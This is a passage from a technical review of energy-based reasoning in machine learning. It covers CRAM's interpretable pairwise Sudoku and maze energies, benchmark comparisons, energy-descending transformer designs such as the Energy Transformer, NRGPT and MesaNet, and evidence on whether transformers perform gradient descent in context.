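Using a fixed step size during training lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, whereas in energy-based transformers it removed nearly all the benefit of extra computation. Each ablation used a single random seed, which makes the smallest differences uncertain but matters little for the largest.

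### Costs and open questions

The researchers list the overhead of computing second derivatives as a limitation, and they wrote custom GPU code to reduce it. On Sudoku, the whole training run still took 15% less computation than GRAM's. On N-Queens and graph coloring, it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as much as GRAM's, mostly because of the extra searches. The method also adds settings to tune, such as noise scale and step size, although the researchers found their choices transferred well between tasks.

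Exploration seems to need plenty of training data. It brought no gain on Maze-Hard, which has only 1,000 training mazes and no added variants. The researchers suspect that this shortage also limited the model's overall performance on Maze-Hard, but they did not test this by varying the amount of data. They also have not shown that the approach works in larger models or outside structured puzzles, for example in language modeling or planning.

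## CRAM: a learned energy whose weights can be read as rules

An EBR computes its energy with a transformer, whose 1.8 million weights are hard to interpret. Hoover and colleagues replaced the transformer with a table of costs. Their model, the Compact Reasoning Associative Memory (CRAM), is a trainable version of the energy that Hopfield and Tank wrote by hand for the traveling salesman problem. It solves 99.996% of Sudoku-Extreme after 42 milliseconds of training, and the table it learns amounts to a list of Sudoku's rules.

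### An energy made of pairwise costs

CRAM treats an answer as a set of cells, each holding one of a few values. Sudoku has 81 cells and 9 values. While a cell i is undecided, it has a list of probabilities p_i, one for each value. The energy is

E(p) = (1/β) Σ_i p_i · log p_i + ½ Σ_{i≠j} p_iᵀ K_ij p_j + Σ_i B_i · p_i

The middle term covers pairs of cells. K_ij is a 9-by-9 table with an energy for every combination of a digit in cell i and a digit in cell j, and p_iᵀ K_ij p_j is the average energy if each cell draws its digit independently. The ½ is there because the sum counts every pair twice. The last term adds an energy for each cell's digit, regardless of the other cells. The first term, weighted by the temperature 1/β, is lowest when each cell's probabilities are spread evenly over the digits. It is zero once every cell has a definite digit, so the total energy is then the sum of the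 pair and single-cell energies.

The Sudoku model has 263,169 adjustable numbers, which make up a table for each of the 3,240 pairs of cells plus the single-cell energy terms. All of them start at zero, and the model receives no information about which cells share a row, column or box.

### A 2×2 example

In a 2×2 Latin square, every row and column contains the digits 1 and 2. The top cells are a and b, and the bottom cells are c and d. In this example, each pair of equal digits in the same row or column adds 1 to the energy, and nothing else adds to it. The clue is a = 1.

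| Top row / bottom row | Equal pairs | E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 / 2 1 | none | 0 |
| 1 2 / 2 2 | b–d, c–d | 2 |
| 1 2 / 1 2 | a–c, b–d | 2 |

When the search updates cell d in the second filling, the digit 2 would add 2 to the energy, because b and c both hold a 2, and the digit 1 would add nothing. The search draws the new digit with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the energy the digit would add and T is the temperature. At T = 0.4, it picks 1, which solves the square, with a probability of 99.3%.

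The third filling is harder to leave. Changing b, c or d alone keeps the energy at 2, so a search that accepts only moves that lower the energy never leaves it. A random draw gives cell c either digit with equal probability. If c becomes 2, the board matches the second filling, and updating d then solves the board.

### The search and its stopping rule

On Sudoku, CRAM runs four such searches from random fillings of the empty cells. Each move picks a random cell whose cost is unusually high compared with solved training boards, then draws a new digit for it. This is a form of Gibbs sampling, which updates one variable at a time given all the others. The temperature falls from 0.40 to 0.31 times the average learned cost over about half a million moves, and then the schedule repeats.

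Hoover and colleagues also define a smooth version that updates all cells at once:

v_i ← (1 − η)v_i − η(Σ_j W_ij p_j + B_i), with p_i = softmax(βv_i)

Here W_ij is a symmetrized version of K_ij and η is the step size. In the limit of small steps, this update never raises the energy. The Sudoku experiments use the random search instead, because noise helps it escape local minima.

The program stops as soon as one of the four boards has an energy at most 0.001 above the highest energy of any training solution. This threshold also works on new puzzles, because every solved Sudoku board breaks no rules and so has an energy close to zero, whatever the clues were. Most learned energies don't allow a fixed threshold, because their lowest value differs from one input to the next.

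### Training without running the search

Maximum likelihood would compare each solution with every possible filling of the empty cells. For a puzzle with 55 empty cells, that means about 3 × 10⁵² boards. CRAM uses pseudolikelihood, which compares the solution y only with boards that differ from it in a single cell. For each empty cell i, it turns the energies of the possible digits into probabilities:

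q_i(a) = exp(−E(y with cell i set to a)) / Σ_b exp(−E(y with cell i set to b))

The loss is the average of −log q_i(correct digit) over the empty cells. The 55 cells require only 495 energies, and all energy terms that do not involve cell i cancel. Training never runs the search, so there are no search steps to backpropagate through.

Suppose the four row and column pairs in the Latin square share one adjustable cost k. Changing any cell of a solved square creates two equal pairs, so the correct digit has probability 1/(1 + exp(−2k)). The loss falls from 0.69 at k = 0 to 0.13 at k = 1 and 0.02 at k = 2, so training raises k. On Sudoku, a penalty on the size of every cost stops this growth and sets costs to exactly zero where the examples show no constraint. Training takes 32 updates on 1,000 solved boards. Before each update, the program renames the digits at random, which in effect builds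 in the assumption that all digits are interchangeable.

Training only on wrong answers close to the data can leave spurious minima farther away. The form of CRAM's energy largely prevents this on Sudoku, because a penalty learned from a one-cell change applies to every board with the same pair of digits in the same two cells, however wrong the rest of the board is. A transformer's energy is not guaranteed to generalize this way.

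Hoover and colleagues trained the same energy with twelve methods. Pseudolikelihood took 50 milliseconds to reach 99% on held-out Sudoku puzzles. Backpropagating through only the last step of a search took 4.6 seconds, and a contrastive method that draws wrong answers from short random searches took 34 seconds. Full unrolled training, which backpropagates through ten steps, solved only 48.8% of test puzzles after about five hours. The energy was easy to learn, so the training method caused this failure. All twelve methods worked on mazes.

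EBRs can't simply switch to pseudolikelihood because it requires correct values for the variables that the energy scores, and the training data contain correct boards but no correct latent states.

### Accuracy and cost

For the comparison, Hoover and colleagues retrained earlier models and scored them on 412,786 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and the 1,000 test mazes of Maze-Unique, which each have only one path from start to goal. The table includes TRMP, a recent looped model, and a version of CRAM with costs set by hand from the rules.

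| Model | Sudoku solved | Operations per Sudoku | Sudoku training | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 54.6% | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 hours | 40.0% |
| TRM | 85.7% | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 hours | 92.2% |
| TRMP | 99.87% | 4.6 × 10¹² | 9.0 hours | 99.2% |
| EBR, best of five | 99.85% | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 hours | 89.8% |
| CRAM | 99.996% | 2.0 × 10⁹ | 0.04 seconds | 100% |
| CRAM, set by hand | 100% | 1.1 × 10⁸ | none | 100% |

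CRAM uses about 1/282 as much computation as the EBR when both solve the same share of puzzles. Its training time excludes a start-up of 0.2 to 0.9 seconds, while the other models' times include start-up. With start-up added, CRAM still trains more than 4,000 times faster than HRM, the next fastest. The maze comparison is less fair because HRM, TRM and the EBR had no published settings for Maze-Unique, so they ran with settings for another maze benchmark.

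With the same search, the hand-set costs solve Sudoku using about a nineteenth of the computation required with the learned costs. The learned costs encode the same rules, but they probably vary enough from pair to pair to make the energy landscape rougher.

On puzzles with several solutions, CRAM and the EBR perform about equally well. In 20 runs on ten-queen boards, CRAM finds 93.6% of the valid solutions, about one percentage point more than the EBR. On coloring problems with ten nodes, the EBR scores 54.8% and CRAM 52.6%.

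### Computation against difficulty

Sudoku-Extreme rates each puzzle by how often a conventional solver has to backtrack. Hoover and colleagues sorted 10,000 test puzzles into eight groups by this rating. CRAM's median computation grew 22-fold from the easiest group to the hardest. The EBR's median stayed between 3.3 × 10¹¹ and 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations in every group, close to the minimum it can use. FRM, another looped model, has no early stopping and used the same amount of computation on every puzzle.

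This measurement, which was missing for energy-based transformers, shows that a search on a learned energy can use more computation on harder problems. The rating measures difficulty for a backtracking solver, which works differently from CRAM's random search, so CRAM's computation would not necessarily have grown with the rating. CRAM's result differs from the EBR's partly because CRAM can stop more often. It checks its energy after every one-cell move, whereas the EBR checks its gradient after a segment of 21 steps, each of which runs the whole transformer forward and backward.

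Stopping early is only useful if the answer is right. The next table shows how often each model's stopping rule ended a single run before its limit, and how many of those runs gave a wrong answer.

| Model | Sudoku runs stopped early | Wrong among these | Wrong among stopped mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 54.5% | 0.62% | 0.16% |
| TRM | 85.8% | 2.37% | 3.54% |
| EqR | 87.5% | 1.61% | 1.06% |
| TRMP | 93.8% | 0.05% | 0.73% |
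| EBR | 99.35% | 0.21% | no rule |
| CRAM | 99.996% | 0% | 0% |

CRAM made 1,238,358 Sudoku searches over three training runs. Of these searches, 51 ran out of computation and none stopped at a wrong board. The first four models use a learned halting head, which estimates whether the answer is right. CRAM's energy instead adds up penalties for broken rules, so its threshold works as an exact check once the penalties are correct. When trained on very few puzzles, CRAM learned incorrect penalties and settled on many wrong boards.

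### Reading the rules from the weights

Each Sudoku cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, which makes 81 × 20 / 2 = 810 constrained pairs. In every training run, CRAM penalized equal digits in exactly these 810 pairs and left all other pairwise penalties at zero. Anyone can therefore check the learned energy against the rules of Sudoku before running the search. With IRED, researchers discovered faults in the energy only by finding invalid boards that had lower energy than the solution.

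He and Wu (2026), in *The Lagrangian Brain*, reached nearly the same list without gradients. Their network alternates between two phases. In the free phase, it strengthens a prohibition against every pattern it produces. In the other, it is given solved puzzles and weakens the prohibitions against the patterns they contain. Prohibitions survive only for patterns that the network produces but real solutions never contain. After 60 rounds, it had stored 98.6% of the 7,290 possible rules, one for each of the 810 pairs and 9 digits. It never broke the remaining rules in its free phase, so it did not store them.

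He and Wu also trained a solver on 1,000 solved puzzles, and it solved all 422,786 test puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme. The solver's force against a broken rule keeps growing until the rule holds, so the search cannot settle on a board that breaks a rule.

CRAM's maze model has only 18 learned weights, which can also be read as rules. The search begins with every open cell marked as part of the path. The cell at the end of a dead end has only one marked neighbor, and under the learned weights, unmarking it lowers the energy. The next cell then has only one marked neighbor and is unmarked in turn, until only the route from start to goal is left. This procedure, called dead-end filling, solves any maze without loops.

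The correct path is not the minimum of the maze energy. On every maze that Hoover and colleagues used for development, a board with no path marked had lower energy than the solution, so an exact solver would return no path. CRAM gets the right answer because it starts from the full board and stops at the first point where no single change lowers the energy. Training with pseudolikelihood did not compare the solution with the board with no path marked, which is many changes away. A reader who treats the costs as an objective will therefore misunderstand what the model does unless they also know where the search starts and when it stops.

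### How much these puzzles can show

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced HRM, presented Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard as challenging tree-search puzzles on which language models failed completely. Hoover and colleagues warn against such benchmarks because the hand-set energy solves every Sudoku-Extreme test puzzle with one distinct cost and every Maze-Unique maze with three. A high score therefore shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells.

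Two cells that share no row, column or box hold the same digit in at least one-ninth of random solved boards, while cells that share one never do. A program that listed the pairs that never match in 100 random boards would recover exactly the 810 constraints with about 99% probability. CRAM needed 30 different puzzles, each with 99 rule-preserving variants, to reach 98% accuracy, and the EBR needed 700.

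CRAM has a built-in advantage over the looped models because it can represent only rules about pairs of cells. The looped models have to find that structure from raw boards, which is an achievement. Before CRAM, other methods had also learned pairwise Sudoku costs from solved puzzles, but they passed the costs to an exact solver. CRAM's contribution is to search on the learned energy directly.

An energy with only pairwise terms can't represent some very small problems. Suppose three cells each hold 0 or 1 and their sum must be even. Any two cells take all four combinations equally often, both in the four valid settings and in the four invalid ones. The two groups therefore have the same average energy whatever the pairwise terms are, so the energy can't separate them.

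Maze-Hard is a more practical example. Its mazes contain loops, and the cells of a loop are not dead ends, so filling never removes the longer way round. CRAM solves none of the test mazes. Hoover and colleagues therefore added a layer of hidden values z, one for each open cell, with the update

z_i ← (sum of the neighbors' z, plus 1 at the goal) / m

where m is learned and greater than 4. The values shrink with each step away from the goal, so a cell can tell from its neighbors which way is shorter. With 29 parameters in total, the extended model solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes in each of three runs, compared with 88.3% for the EBR. However, its designers knew in advance that distance to the goal was the missing quantity. They regard learning such hidden quantities without that knowledge as an open problem.

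The Maze-Hard score also partly measures whether a model picks the same shortest path as the benchmark's labelling program. Every training maze examined during development has at least 512 shortest paths, and the benchmark accepts only the one that the program found by trying directions in a fixed order. The extended model can learn that order because it has adjustable preferences for direction. This may explain part of its lead over the EBR, which scored higher when any shortest path counted.

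Hoover and colleagues expect CRAM's simple energy to struggle on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a new rule from a few examples, and they report no score. TRM, which CRAM beats easily on Sudoku, solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 with two attempts per puzzle, according to *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. CRAM's lead on Sudoku is therefore weak evidence about which design can handle a wider range of problems.

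The same caution applies to Kona, a commercial energy-based model. When Logical Intelligence launched it in January 2026, chief executive Eve Bodnia said it showed "the first credible signs of AGI". The main public evidence is a Sudoku demonstration. The company's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in 313 milliseconds on average, and that solving nearly 13,000 puzzles cost about $4 in computing. A group of language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% with code execution switched off.

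Logical Intelligence does not identify the puzzle set, so 96.2% can't be compared directly with the scores on Sudoku-Extreme. Its *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) describes a learned energy that scores whole reasoning traces in a continuous latent space and guides their revision with approximate gradients. It gives no equations, model size or training details. The company argues that an architecture that fails at Sudoku can't be expected to supervise industrial control systems. Even if that were true, success at Sudoku would not show that Kona can supervise them. CRAM would not be trusted to run a power grid, yet it solves nearly every hard puzzle with about 7,700 nonzero weights.

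## Optimization inside transformer layers, designed and emergent

A network can also minimize an energy internally, with each layer acting as one step. Some transformers are designed to work this way, and researchers have found that ordinary training can produce something similar in small transformers. The evidence that large language models do the same is much weaker.

### Attention as a step on an energy

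In a transformer, the vector for each token gives rise to three others, a query, a key and a value. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds the weighted average of the values to the token's vector. According to *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), this is the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, apart from a final multiplication by the value weights. For a query q and stored keys k_i, the energy is, up to a constant,

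E(q) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β k_i · q) + ½‖q‖²

The energy's gradient with respect to the query q is q minus the softmax-weighted average of the keys, so a gradient descent step of size 1 replaces q with that average. Take two one-dimensional keys, 1 and −1, with an inverse temperature β of 2 and a query of 0.5. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the first step moves the query to 0.76. The second moves it to 0.91, and further steps converge near 0.96, close to the stored key 1.

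The descent is guaranteed because the keys stay fixed. In a transformer, the keys come from tokens that also change, so repeated attention can raise or lower this energy.

### The Energy Transformer

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, wrote an energy that allows for moving keys. Their network applies a single block repeatedly instead of passing the tokens through a stack of different layers. Each token A has a vector x_A and a normalized version g_A, which layer normalization rescales to a standard size. With one attention head, the energy is the sum of two terms:

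E_att = −(1/β) Σ_C log Σ_{B≠C} exp(β K_B · Q_C)

E_mem = −Σ_B Σ_μ G(ξ_μ · g_B)

The first is low when each token's query Q matches the keys K of a few other tokens. The second is low when each token resembles some of the learned patterns ξ_μ, with G measuring the strength of the match. Each pass through the block takes the step

x_A ← x_A − α ∂E/∂g_A

The step changes x_A, but the gradient is taken with respect to g_A. A small change in x_A changes g_A through a matrix M, so the energy changes by −α(∂E/∂g_A)ᵀM(∂E/∂g_A), summed over the tokens. For layer normalization this change is never positive, so the energy does not increase. The proof covers continuous motion, and an implementation that takes finite steps can still overshoot.

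The gradient of E_att has two parts. The first is ordinary attention, except that the query and key weights also determine the values. The second, which ordinary attention lacks, arises because moving a token changes its key, which affects every token that attends to it. Including the second part doubles the arithmetic of attention, but without it the energy could rise.

Hoover and colleagues used unrolled training. They hid half the patches of each photograph, ran the block repeatedly and penalized the squared error on the hidden patches. The trained model continued textures such as dog fur convincingly but missed larger structures, such as the second eye of a white dog. The attention energy mattered most in the early steps, when it brought in information from visible patches. The memory energy sharpened the result later.

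The design also did well on graphs. In detecting anomalous accounts in a social network with 1% of accounts labeled, it scored 79.1, against 75.9 for the best competitor. In classifying whole graphs, mostly molecules, it beat the best earlier result on seven of eight datasets. However, that version used several blocks in a row, so the energy is guaranteed to descend only within each block, not across the whole network.

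### NRGPT and the conditions for descent

The extra part of the gradient lets later tokens influence earlier ones. A language model has to mask that influence, but a mask alone breaks the guarantee of descent. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, instead gave each token its own energy:

E_A = −(1/β) log Σ_{B<A} exp(β g_Bᵀ J g_A) + F(g_A)

J combines the query and key weights, and F is an energy for the feedforward part of the block. Each token takes steps on its own energy only,

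x_A ← x_A − η ∂E_A/∂g_A

where η is a matrix that training can adjust. The vector starts as the embedding of the current token, and the repeated steps turn it into a prediction of the next one.

Dehmamy and colleagues prove that the energy eventually falls if η is a diagonal matrix whose entries are a positive multiple of the layer normalization's scaling factors. The first token depends on no other, so its energy falls until the token settles. Each later token's energy landscape keeps changing until the tokens before it have settled, so its energy can rise until then and falls afterward. In 30-step runs on nested list arithmetic, the energies rose and fell at first but ended below their starting values.

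Without layer normalization, the condition is looser, and the matrix η may include a component that moves the token in a direction of constant energy, as long as the rest of η never moves it toward higher energy.

These conditions do not necessarily produce the best models. When η is learned without constraints, the updates may use the gradient of the energy without always lowering the energy. Good predictions seem to require at most that an energy exists, not that every update lowers it.

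The changing landscapes also make it harder to stop early. An Energy-Based Reasoner can stop when its gradient is small, but in NRGPT a small gradient may be temporary. Processing tokens one at a time, with all earlier ones fixed, would make the stopping rule reliable but give up the parallel processing that makes transformers fast to train.

On web text, a looped GPT that repeats one block reached a validation loss of 3.454 and NRGPT reached 3.467, a difference well within the variation between runs. Requiring the block to be the gradient of an energy therefore had little effect on the loss. An ordinary 12-layer GPT of the same width reached 2.921. It had 124 million parameters, compared with 85 million for the looped GPT and 90 million for NRGPT, so most of the gap comes from repeating one block instead of using 12 different ones. NRGPT also needs up to twice as much arithmetic per block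 as the looped GPT, and its results depend more on the training settings.

### Layers that fit a model to the context

Another family of designs leaves the token vectors alone and searches for a small model of the text read so far. It builds on linear attention, which drops the softmax and stores the earlier tokens in a single matrix Φ. Each new token adds the product of its value v and key k,

Φ ← Φ + η v kᵀ

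and the layer's output is Φq, where q is the current query. The memory required stays the same however long the text is.

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, describe Φ as a linear model that learns to map keys to values, with every token as a new training example. The update above is then a gradient step on the loss −vᵀΦk. A step on the squared error ½‖v − Φk‖² gives a different layer, DeltaNet:

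Φ ← Φ + η (v − Φk)kᵀ

DeltaNet stores only the part of the value that the matrix Φ does not yet predict. Layers like this are called test-time training layers because they continue to train a small model while the main network's weights stay fixed. Other versions train a small neural network instead of a matrix, learn from several tokens at once, or add momentum to the update steps.

MesaNet's layer, the Mesa layer, solves the regression problem instead of taking one step on it. At every token it finds the Φ that minimizes

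½ Σ_i ζ_i ‖v_i − Φk_i‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ)

The factors ζ_i let older tokens fade, and the second term, a regularizer, penalizes large entries in Φ. The solution gives the output

Φq = G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, with G = Σ ζ_i v_i k_iᵀ and H = Σ ζ_i k_i k_iᵀ

An example with single numbers shows what the inverse contributes. Each number in a sequence is the key for the next one. The sequence 1, 2, 4 gives the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the layer has to predict what follows 4. The table uses η = 0.2, starts from Φ = 0, and assumes no fading and a negligible regularizer.

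| Layer | Prediction after 1, 2, 4 | Prediction after 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 8 | 54 |
| DeltaNet | 6.7 | 44.3 |
| Mesa layer | 8 | 27 |

Linear attention gets the first sequence right only because its step size, 0.2, happens to equal one divided by the sum of the squared keys, 1 + 4. In the second sequence that sum is 10, so the same step size is twice as large as it should be. The Mesa layer divides by each sequence's own sum. Real linear attention and DeltaNet layers can partly compensate by computing the step size from the input.

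### How the number of solver steps varies

For vectors, the division requires solving a system of linear equations, (H + Λ)q\* = q. MesaNet solves this with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution step by step. With zero steps the layer reduces to linear attention, and each step takes roughly as much compute as another linear attention layer.

The number of steps needed depends on how unevenly H + Λ stretches different directions. In trained models, von Oswald and colleagues found that the equations for one or two heads in each layer become harder to solve as the text gets longer, while the others stay easy. Their models train with 30 steps everywhere. At test time, stopping each solver once its error fell below a threshold took about 9 steps on average and performed as well as using all 30. Cutting the steps equally everywhere did more harm, especially late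 in the text.

This is clear evidence that computation varies with the input in a billion-parameter language model. However, it varies with how hard the equations are to solve numerically, and they are not necessarily harder when the next word is harder to predict. The problem also has a single minimum, so a longer search cannot reach a different one. If the solution gives a bad prediction, the cause is the keys and values.

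After training on 50 billion tokens, the billion-parameter MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79 on six test sets. This matched an ordinary transformer and was slightly better than the 13.87 of Gated DeltaNet, the best competing recurrent layer. MesaNet was much worse than the transformer at retrieving facts from earlier in the text, with 41.8% accuracy against 52.3%. It has to compress the context into a matrix of fixed size, whereas ordinary attention can access every earlier token.

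Engineers chose the layer's squared-error loss and solver, but training determines what the keys and values represent, and so what the layer learns to predict and from which information. The MesaNet paper describes this as discovering the objectives, but not the optimizers, through training.

### How ordinary attention can take a gradient step

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. One proposed explanation is that their layers have learned to fit a small model to the examples, as MesaNet is designed to do.

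A short derivation shows that this is possible. Let s_1, …, s_t be a sequence of vectors in which each is an unknown linear function of the one before. A linear model Φ has the following loss on the pairs seen so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ_i ‖s_{i+1} − Φs_i‖²

The gradient is −Σ_i (s_{i+1} − Φs_i)s_iᵀ. One step of size η from an initial guess Φ₀ therefore gives

Φ₁ = Φ₀ + η Σ_i (s_{i+1} − Φ₀s_i)s_iᵀ

and the new model's prediction for the next vector is

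Φ₁s_t = Φ₀s_t + η Σ_i (s_{i+1} − Φ₀s_i)(s_i · s_t)

The last expression is linear attention, with s_t as the query, the earlier vectors s_i as the keys, and the errors of the initial guess as the values. The layer adds the weighted errors to the old prediction, Φ₀s_t, which the token already contains. It doesn't have to construct the matrix Φ₁, because it computes Φ₁s_t directly. With Φ₀ = 0, this is the calculation in the linear-attention row of the table above.

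The derivation requires each token to contain both an input, s_i, and its target, s_{i+1}, but an ordinary token contains only one vector. An earlier layer would have to copy each vector into the next token.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, gave explicit weights for such a layer and proved that they work. They also showed how several layers can do better than a single step. The early layers approximate the multiplication by (H + Λ)⁻¹, known as preconditioning, and one gradient step then gives nearly the least-squares answer.

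### What training produced

To find out whether training produces this algorithm, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next vector in artificial sequences. Each sequence followed its own random rule, so memorizing rules could not help. The rules were rotations or reflections with a little added noise. They roughly preserve a vector's length, so a single step size suits these sequences better than it suits the doubling and tripling sequences in the table.

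The match was closest for a single layer of linear attention whose tokens already held the required pairs. Its error converged to that of one gradient step with the best step size and initial guess. Its weights had the predicted pattern, and averaging them with the constructed weights barely changed its performance. The results about the weights are strong evidence because they compare the weights directly. But one layer of linear attention can only compute sums of products like those in the derivation, so training could have produced few other algorithms.

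For six layers, the researchers could describe each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy. They found the resulting formula hard to interpret and could not match it exactly to their multi-layer construction, so they used probes, which are linear decoders trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. They trained one probe to decode the next vector and another to decode the preconditioned input. Both became more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts, as the construction predicts.

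The researchers then studied complete transformers with softmax attention, feedforward layers and ordinary tokens. The first layer learned to copy the previous vector into the current token, which creates the pairs the derivation assumes. They also replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear one trained to imitate it. When the input vectors had enough dimensions, the replacement worked well for every layer except the first.

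That result counts against a rival explanation based on induction heads, circuits that find the most similar earlier token and copy what came after it. An induction head also begins by copying the previous token, but its second stage needs a sharply peaked softmax, so a linear layer could not imitate that stage well. Predicting from similar past vectors also became less accurate as the number of dimensions grew, while least squares lost little accuracy.

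As context length grew, the errors of three- and seven-layer transformers fell in almost exactly the same way as those of the constructed algorithm after three and seven steps. This agreement is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformers, but it is still weaker evidence than the match in weights. Least squares is close to the best possible predictor for these sequences, so any good algorithm would produce a similar curve. A successful probe shows that a quantity is present, but not that later layers use it.

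The researchers also tested the trained transformers on unfamiliar data: ordinary regression problems, written as an input, its answer, the next input, its answer and so on. The transformers improved with more examples, but less than they could have. The learned optimizer still worked, but the first layer kept pairing every vector with the next one, so the optimizer also tried to predict each new input from the previous answer. A least-squares program given the same faulty pairs made similar errors. Training a separator token to place between the examples reduced the transformers' errors.

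Theory supports the single-layer result under restrictions. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem if the first vectors of the training sequences satisfy a certain condition. Recovering the rule that generated the sequences requires a stricter condition, so a trained layer can perform gradient descent and still predict incorrectly. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also treats whether suitable weights exist and whether training finds them as separate questions.

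### Whether language models do the same

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the much stronger claim that GPT models in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. As evidence, they reported that adding examples to a real language model's prompt and fine-tuning the model on the same examples caused similar changes inside it.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that the comparison between in-context learning and gradient descent lacked an essential control, a model with random weights, which cannot learn from examples. On five datasets, the similarity between the changes in attention layers' outputs averaged about 0.09 for both the trained model and the random one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The original measure's normalization could also give two unrelated random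 changes a score of 0.25. A second measure, based on the attention weights, was higher for the trained model, at about 0.22 compared with 0.15.

Information also flows differently in the two processes. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer using gradients from the layers after it, while an example in the prompt can affect a layer only through the layers before it. When Deutch and colleagues changed fine-tuning to follow this order, the average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. These findings don't contradict the results on artificial sequences, where gradient descent trains a small model of the context without changing the transformer's own weights.

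Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, questioned whether those results carry over to real models. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result regardless of their order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when its examples were rearranged. This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the full set, but does not by itself rule out an algorithm that learns from one example at a time, as DeltaNet does, because the result of such an algorithm also depends on the order.

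Shen and colleagues also point out that, scaled to LLaMA's size, the construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, far more than LLaMA's actual matrices have. This objection is less convincing, since a change of coordinates can fill a matrix with nonzero numbers without changing what the network computes. More importantly, their direct comparisons showed that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's output probabilities differently, and that the accuracy of the two methods varied differently with the dataset and the number of examples. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

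Most of the positive evidence comes from a narrow range of conditions. According to *Learning without training* (2025), studies of standard transformers have largely used prompts made of input-output pairs. Some attention heads in a large language model may still fit small linear models to parts of a text. To show this, researchers would need to find those heads and check that changing the pairs they learn from changes the model's predictions in the same way it would change those of a least-squares fit.

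### Whether every transformer descends an energy

Some researchers go further and interpret attention in general as minimization, whatever the training data. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, start from a token z surrounded by other tokens h_i. At a temperature of 1, their energy is

F(z) = −log Σ_i exp(−½‖z − Wh_i‖²)

which is low when z is close to some of the transformed tokens Wh_i. If z and all the Wh_i have the same length, the squared distance depends only on the dot product z · Wh_i. A gradient step then becomes

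z ← z + η Σ_i p_i Wh_i

where the p_i are softmax weights. This is ordinary attention, provided that the combined query and key weights equal W and the value weights equal ηW.

Standard transformers do not satisfy the second condition, because they learn the value weights W_V separately. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the extra freedom may allow a better optimization path. But it can also mean that the update is not the gradient of any energy, since such a gradient must have a symmetric matrix of derivatives. For one attention head this matrix is W_V C Wᵀ, where C is the covariance of the surrounding tokens under the attention weights. If W is invertible, the matrix is symmetric in every context only when W_V is a multiple of W.

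The interpretation also treats the other tokens as fixed. In a real transformer all tokens change at once, which is why the Energy Transformer needed an extra term and why energies in NRGPT can rise before they fall. Each layer of a standard transformer also has its own weights and therefore its own energy, so a step that lowers one layer's energy may raise the next layer's.

The claim that transformer layers descend an energy is empty if the energy can be chosen freely enough, because any single update u to a representation z is a gradient step on the energy −u · z. To give the claim content, researchers would have to fix one energy in advance and show that it falls from layer to layer on new inputs. They could also remove the part of each update that does not follow the gradient. If predictions stayed almost as good, the part that does follow it would account for most of the model's performance.

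The interpretation could also suggest better designs. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats each attention and feedforward layer as a single gradient step, uses this to derive ties between their weights, and reports improvements in text modeling. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (Gai, Huang and Wu, 2026) keeps the attention and feedforward layers but changes how their outputs update the tokens, copying the rules of well-known optimizers. Momentum, for example, carries part of each layer's update into the next.

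| Update rule | Validation loss on web text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer (gradient descent) | 3.008 |
| Adam | 2.991 |
| Muon | 3.010 |
| Nesterov momentum | 2.941 |
| Triple momentum | 2.934 |

The momentum models had about 163 million parameters, and the ordinary transformer had 124 million. On a dataset of simple stories, widening the ordinary transformer to the same size closed about 40% of the performance gap, so most of the gain came from the update rule.

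The optimizer analogy helped to find this improvement, but the improvement only partly supports the analogy. Adam and Muon train networks very effectively, yet they helped little or not at all as update rules between layers. Gai and colleagues suggest that layer normalization and attention already do much of what these methods add. Momentum also gives the network a second channel for carrying information from layer to layer, which could improve predictions even if the layers were not descending any energy.

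## Planning actions against a learned cost in a latent world model

A robot can also choose its actions by minimizing an energy. The input x consists of an image of the current scene and an image of the goal, and the candidate y is a sequence of actions. A world model is a network that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. The energy is low when the world model predicts that the actions will bring the scene close to the goal.

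### The rollout and the planning cost

Predicting future images pixel by pixel is slow, and most of the detail doesn't matter for the task. Latent world models therefore predict compressed states. An encoder turns each image o into a latent state z, and the world model f then predicts one state after another, which is called a rollout:

z₁ = enc(o₁), ẑ₂ = f(z₁, a₁), ẑ₃ = f(ẑ₂, a₂), and so on

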